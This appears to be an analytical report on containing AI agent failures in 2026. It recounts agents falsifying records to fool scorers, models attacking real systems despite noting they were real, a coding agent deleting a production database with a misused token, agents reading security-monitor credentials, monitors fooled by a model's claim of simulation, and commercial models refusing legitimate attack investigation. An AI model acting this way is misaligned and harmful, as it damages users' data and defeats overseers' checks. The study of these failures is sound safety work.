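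The agents were working around obstacles to their task, not resisting the people in charge. Some tried to falsify the records of what they had done. In every such case that Wijk and colleagues saw, the agents' written reasoning was about fooling the automated scorer, not people. An agent that put the same effort into avoiding shutdown would be much harder to stop, but these incidents are poor evidence of how likely an agent is to do that.

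A model may also help by stopping on its own. In one of Anthropic's incidents, an internal research model broke into a company's application, later concluded that the target was real and ended the attack. Anthropic then restarted the model from points in the recorded run and let it continue, a test that nobody can run on the Flash Crash. In most of these reruns the model went on attacking, and Anthropic wrote that the original ending may have been "a lucky outcome". This is close to Pritchard's definition of luck, since the circumstances were nearly the same and the usual result was worse.

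Another model, Claude Opus 4.7, attacked a real company in four runs. Each time, it wrote in its reasoning that the system was real, but this never led it to stop.

Newer models do better but are still unreliable. When Anthropic recreated the Mythos 5 incident as a simulation, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, compared with about 30% for the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. At a 30% rate, four runs in a row would pass without such an action about a quarter of the time, so a few good outcomes would be weak evidence about these models too.

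### Undoing the damage

On Friday 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the main database of PocketOS, a small company that makes booking software for car rental firms. The company's founder, Crane, recounts in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that the agent ran into a login problem during a routine task in a test version of the system. In an unrelated file it found an access token, which works like a password for programs, and used it to delete a storage volume at the hosting company, Railway. The deletion took nine seconds and seemed to have destroyed the backups too, because Railway kept them in the same volume.

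Crane restored a three-month-old copy of the database. On Saturday customers came to collect their cars, and the rental firms had no record of these customers. Crane spent the day helping the firms reconstruct bookings from payment records, calendars and e-mails. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still could not say whether it would be able to recover the missing data.

On 27 April, Crane announced that Railway had recovered the deleted database. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) describes the recovery as apparently complete. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab writes on Railway's behalf that the company keeps "disaster backups" at another site, whether or not customers set up their own. Customers could already reverse deletions made through Railway's website, but the agent had sent its command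 by a different route. Railway has since made deletions by that route reversible for 48 hours.

Railway's disaster backups were a designed barrier, but they were meant for broken hardware and natural disasters. They also cover only some deletions. In *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, another Railway customer, docrocket-mad, asked for the same help after a command wiped a business's database but left the volume in place. The reply was that Railway could not reverse such a command unless the customer had made backups. If the PocketOS agent had emptied the database instead of deleting the volume, only the three-month-old copy might have survived.

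Coding agents had deleted data before. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026) describes how one at the software company Replit reportedly deleted a live database in July 2025, despite repeated instructions not to change anything. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026) describes how an agent called OpenClaw deleted e-mails belonging to a safety director at Meta. The director believed the agent had lost an instruction to wait for approval when it summarised a long conversation.

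A similar story from Swedish television turned out to be doubtful. In October 2026, the newspaper Aftonbladet reported, citing unnamed sources, that an AI agent had erased the finished second season of the reality show *The Challenge Sverige*. Gil (2026) notes in *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes an Entire Season of Reality TV Show* that the premiere was weeks away, and Euronews' *Did an AI agent delete an entire season* (2026) put the loss at hundreds of days of work.

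*No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series* (Priestley, 2026) reports that the broadcaster, TV4, investigated the deletion and found that human error caused it, with no AI involved. A backup had also failed. The raw footage survived, so the producers could edit the season again, and TV4 moved the premiere to 2027. The case probably doesn't belong on a list of AI failures, but it shows that a backup can fail whether a person or an AI deletes the original.

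Some of the harm at Hugging Face was harder to reverse. Its staff could replace stolen passwords and rebuild machines, but they could not undo the copying of four private collections of code. The company was fortunate that the agents did not do much more serious damage, because they had enough access to do so. Forlini quotes an employee who said that whenever the agents sent a destructive command to the company's cloud services, they used a setting that only simulates the result.

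Whether the damage can be reversed therefore still depends on much the same things: separate backups, delays before a deletion becomes final, and the kind of damage done. But AI has added a new kind of user that can set off a deletion without understanding what will be lost.

### How much time people have

Those nine seconds were too short for anyone at PocketOS to step in. OpenAI had twelve days and still did not notice, so it needed better monitoring more than it needed extra time.

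Speed may matter most in financial markets, where trading programs already react within milliseconds. AI could also speed up decisions that people now make over days, such as whether to withdraw money from a fund or stop lending to a bank. The slowness of these decisions helped keep the Flash Crash from harming the wider economy. The economists Jon Danielsson and Andreas Uthemann have argued that with AI, a crisis that once took days or weeks could unfold in minutes or hours.

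In *Financial Stability in Focus* (April 2025), the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which watches for threats to the British financial system, was mainly concerned that firms using similar AI models could take similar positions and then all sell at once under stress. It also warned that a trading model might learn that turmoil is profitable and act to make it more likely. Such a model would be harder to stop than Knight's router, which did not profit from the disruption.

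In *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (2025), Winston Dou, Itay Goldstein and Yan Ji simulated a market in which programs learned to trade by trial and error. The programs earned more than they would have in a competitive market, although they did not communicate and nobody had told them to cooperate. In some conditions this happened because they had all learned the same bias. The simulation was not about crashes, but it suggests that programs can come to act alike without any connection between them that a regulator could cut.

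Anne Lundgaard Hansen and Seung Jung Lee tested AI models on a classic herding experiment in *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI* (2025), a US Federal Reserve working paper. Each trader has some private information and can see what earlier traders did. The models relied more on their own information than human participants had, which would make bubbles less likely. However, when explicitly told to maximise profit, they followed the herd in situations where that was profitable. The experiments did not include a real panic, so it is still unknown whether AI would leave people less time to react in one.

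### Errors that pass from one agent to another

Companies increasingly have several AI agents work together on a task, each using what the others have written. *From Spark to Fire* (2026) tests what happens to a single false statement in such a group. The researchers put the statement into the first agent's instructions and measured what share of the agents had adopted it after each message. When the agents worked in a chain, the error spread one step at a time.

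An agent that receives messages from several others is more likely to adopt an error. If each mention independently has a probability *q* of making the agent adopt it, the probability after *k* mentions is 1 − (1 − *q*)^*k*. When *q* is 20%, that gives 49% after three mentions and 67% after five. People have good reason to trust a claim more when several colleagues have checked it separately. But agents that all copied the claim from the same source have not checked it, so their agreement is no more useful than CrowdStrike's several tests, which all had the same gap.

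Agents can also correct one another, so *Hallucination Cascade* (2026) measures both effects. The study ran a two-agent chain and a three-agent chain 250 times each, which gave 1,250 responses to evaluate, and also tried chains of five and seven agents. Some runs included an error inserted early on, and the study recorded whether later agents corrected, weakened, preserved or amplified it.

How far an error will spread is fairly predictable, at least in the laboratory. In *From Local Errors to System Failures*, Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026) measured how individual agents respond to mistakes in what they read, then used this to predict how errors would move through a group. They tested three models from the Qwen family, six ways of organising the agents and ten sets of knowledge and reasoning questions. The average correlation between prediction and result was 0.84, where 1 would mean the method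 ranked every case in the right order. A simpler statistical method scored 0.47.

The designers of a group of agents have a map of how its parts depend on each other, which nobody has for world markets, but that map may be wrong. OpenAI meant its agents to be isolated, so a map of the intended connections would have shown no links between them. Yet of the 533 agents active on the message board as the attack on Hugging Face grew, over 90% quickly joined in.

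These experiments used questions with right and wrong answers. A wrong answer is easier to undo than a deleted database, so the experiments are better evidence of how errors spread than of how much harm they would do.

### Repair tools that share the fault

A technician could delete CrowdStrike's faulty file without using CrowdStrike's software, but people who investigate AI failures often need AI because the records are too long for anyone to read. Wijk and colleagues used GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind about 5% of the agents in the attack, to analyse about 1,300 transcripts, many of them very long. They found that it often adopted the point of view of the agents it was reviewing, and they could not rule out that it had misled them. Agents had also falsified entries in at least 96 of the transcripts, although all the falsified entries the researchers found were small tests.

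Automatic monitors can have the same weakness. Anthropic tested whether a new set of monitors, which read a model's written reasoning after the event, would have caught its incidents. They missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model had written that everything around it was simulated, and the monitors treated this claim as true.

OpenAI's agents also gained access to parts of the company's defences. Axios reports that they could read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for its security monitoring tool.

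Hugging Face's staff first tried to analyse the attack with commercial AI models, which Forlini identifies as Anthropic's. The models refused much of the work because their safety rules could not distinguish investigating an attack from planning one. The staff switched to GLM-5.2, a freely available Chinese model that they could run on their own computers. Organisations can prepare for such refusals by choosing a model of this kind in advance, just as they can keep a backup offline.

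### Counting agent failures

Individual incidents cannot show how often agents fail or how often people contain the failure. Researchers have begun to compile larger collections. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) identifies 695 incidents in which an agent's dealings with people went wrong, drawn from 3,754 records, some of them duplicates, in two public databases. *The Law of Stop* (2026) uses 1,480 incidents from 2003 to 2026, all from one of those databases, to study how AI systems are stopped.

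These numbers are not failure rates, because nobody knows how many tasks agents completed without trouble. The collection of 695 also leaves out cases with no actual failure or harm, so it cannot show how often barriers work. *The Agent Incident Registry* partly addresses this problem by recording whether an event harmed someone or only demonstrated that harm was possible.

Public databases also miss failures that nobody reports. Without Anthropic's search, its incidents might never have been recorded in one, since the victims the company reached had not noticed them. The search comes closer to the nuclear industry's near-complete record, because Anthropic checked its test runs regardless of how they had ended. It initially found six runs that had broken into real systems, or about one in 23,500. But few of the runs it searched had the same faulty set-up as those six, so the rate is a poor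 guide to agents in ordinary use.

### Reasons to expect containment

AI can make detection and repair faster. Hugging Face's monitoring system, which uses a language model to sort through security alerts, helped reveal the intrusion. The staff then used AI to reconstruct more than 17,000 recorded events in hours, which they said would usually take days. Ordinary automation helped in one of Anthropic's incidents, after Mythos 5 published a harmful software package on PyPI, a public software library. PyPI's security systems removed the package after about an hour, but by then 15 real systems had downloaded and run it.

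Companies can also limit what agents are allowed to do. The PocketOS agent could delete the database only because its token, which was meant for managing web addresses, gave access to the whole account. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* proposes that providers make promises that others can check, such as never taking a destructive action without recorded consent. Such a promise could have exposed the Replit deletion as a violation if Replit had labelled the database tool as destructive. It would work less well for general commands, because the scheme can require approval for a command but cannot identify which files it will delete.

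The most serious incidents happened during tests with some safeguards turned off. Anthropic found that the filters on one of its public models would have blocked all three incidents it studied in depth. This is encouraging, but the company already knew what had happened when it ran the check, just as CrowdStrike could be confident after its outage that the same fault would not recur.

Defenders can add that most agent errors so far have stayed within one organisation. The best-documented deletions roughly fit this pattern, although PocketOS's customers suffered too. The point about reach is fair, but it may not hold as companies connect their agents to one another.

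| Condition | With AI agents in 2026 | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| People can find the source and switch it off | Weakened | Switching off worked, but people noticed days or months late |
| The source does not adapt | Weakened most | OpenAI's agents found a new route within three days |
| People can undo the effects | Mostly unchanged | It still depends on backups, delays and the kind of damage |
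| People have time to act | Weakened for single actions, unknown for markets | A deletion can take seconds; nobody has seen AI traders in a major panic |
| Repair tools do not depend on what failed | Weakened where AI checks AI | Monitors and investigators can be misled by the models they examine |

Companies can address most of these by watching their agents more closely, keeping backups out of reach, delaying deletions and using monitors that do not rely on a model's own explanations. Adaptation is harder to remove because it is part of what makes agents useful. OpenAI had deliberately trained the main model in the Hugging Face attack to be persistent.
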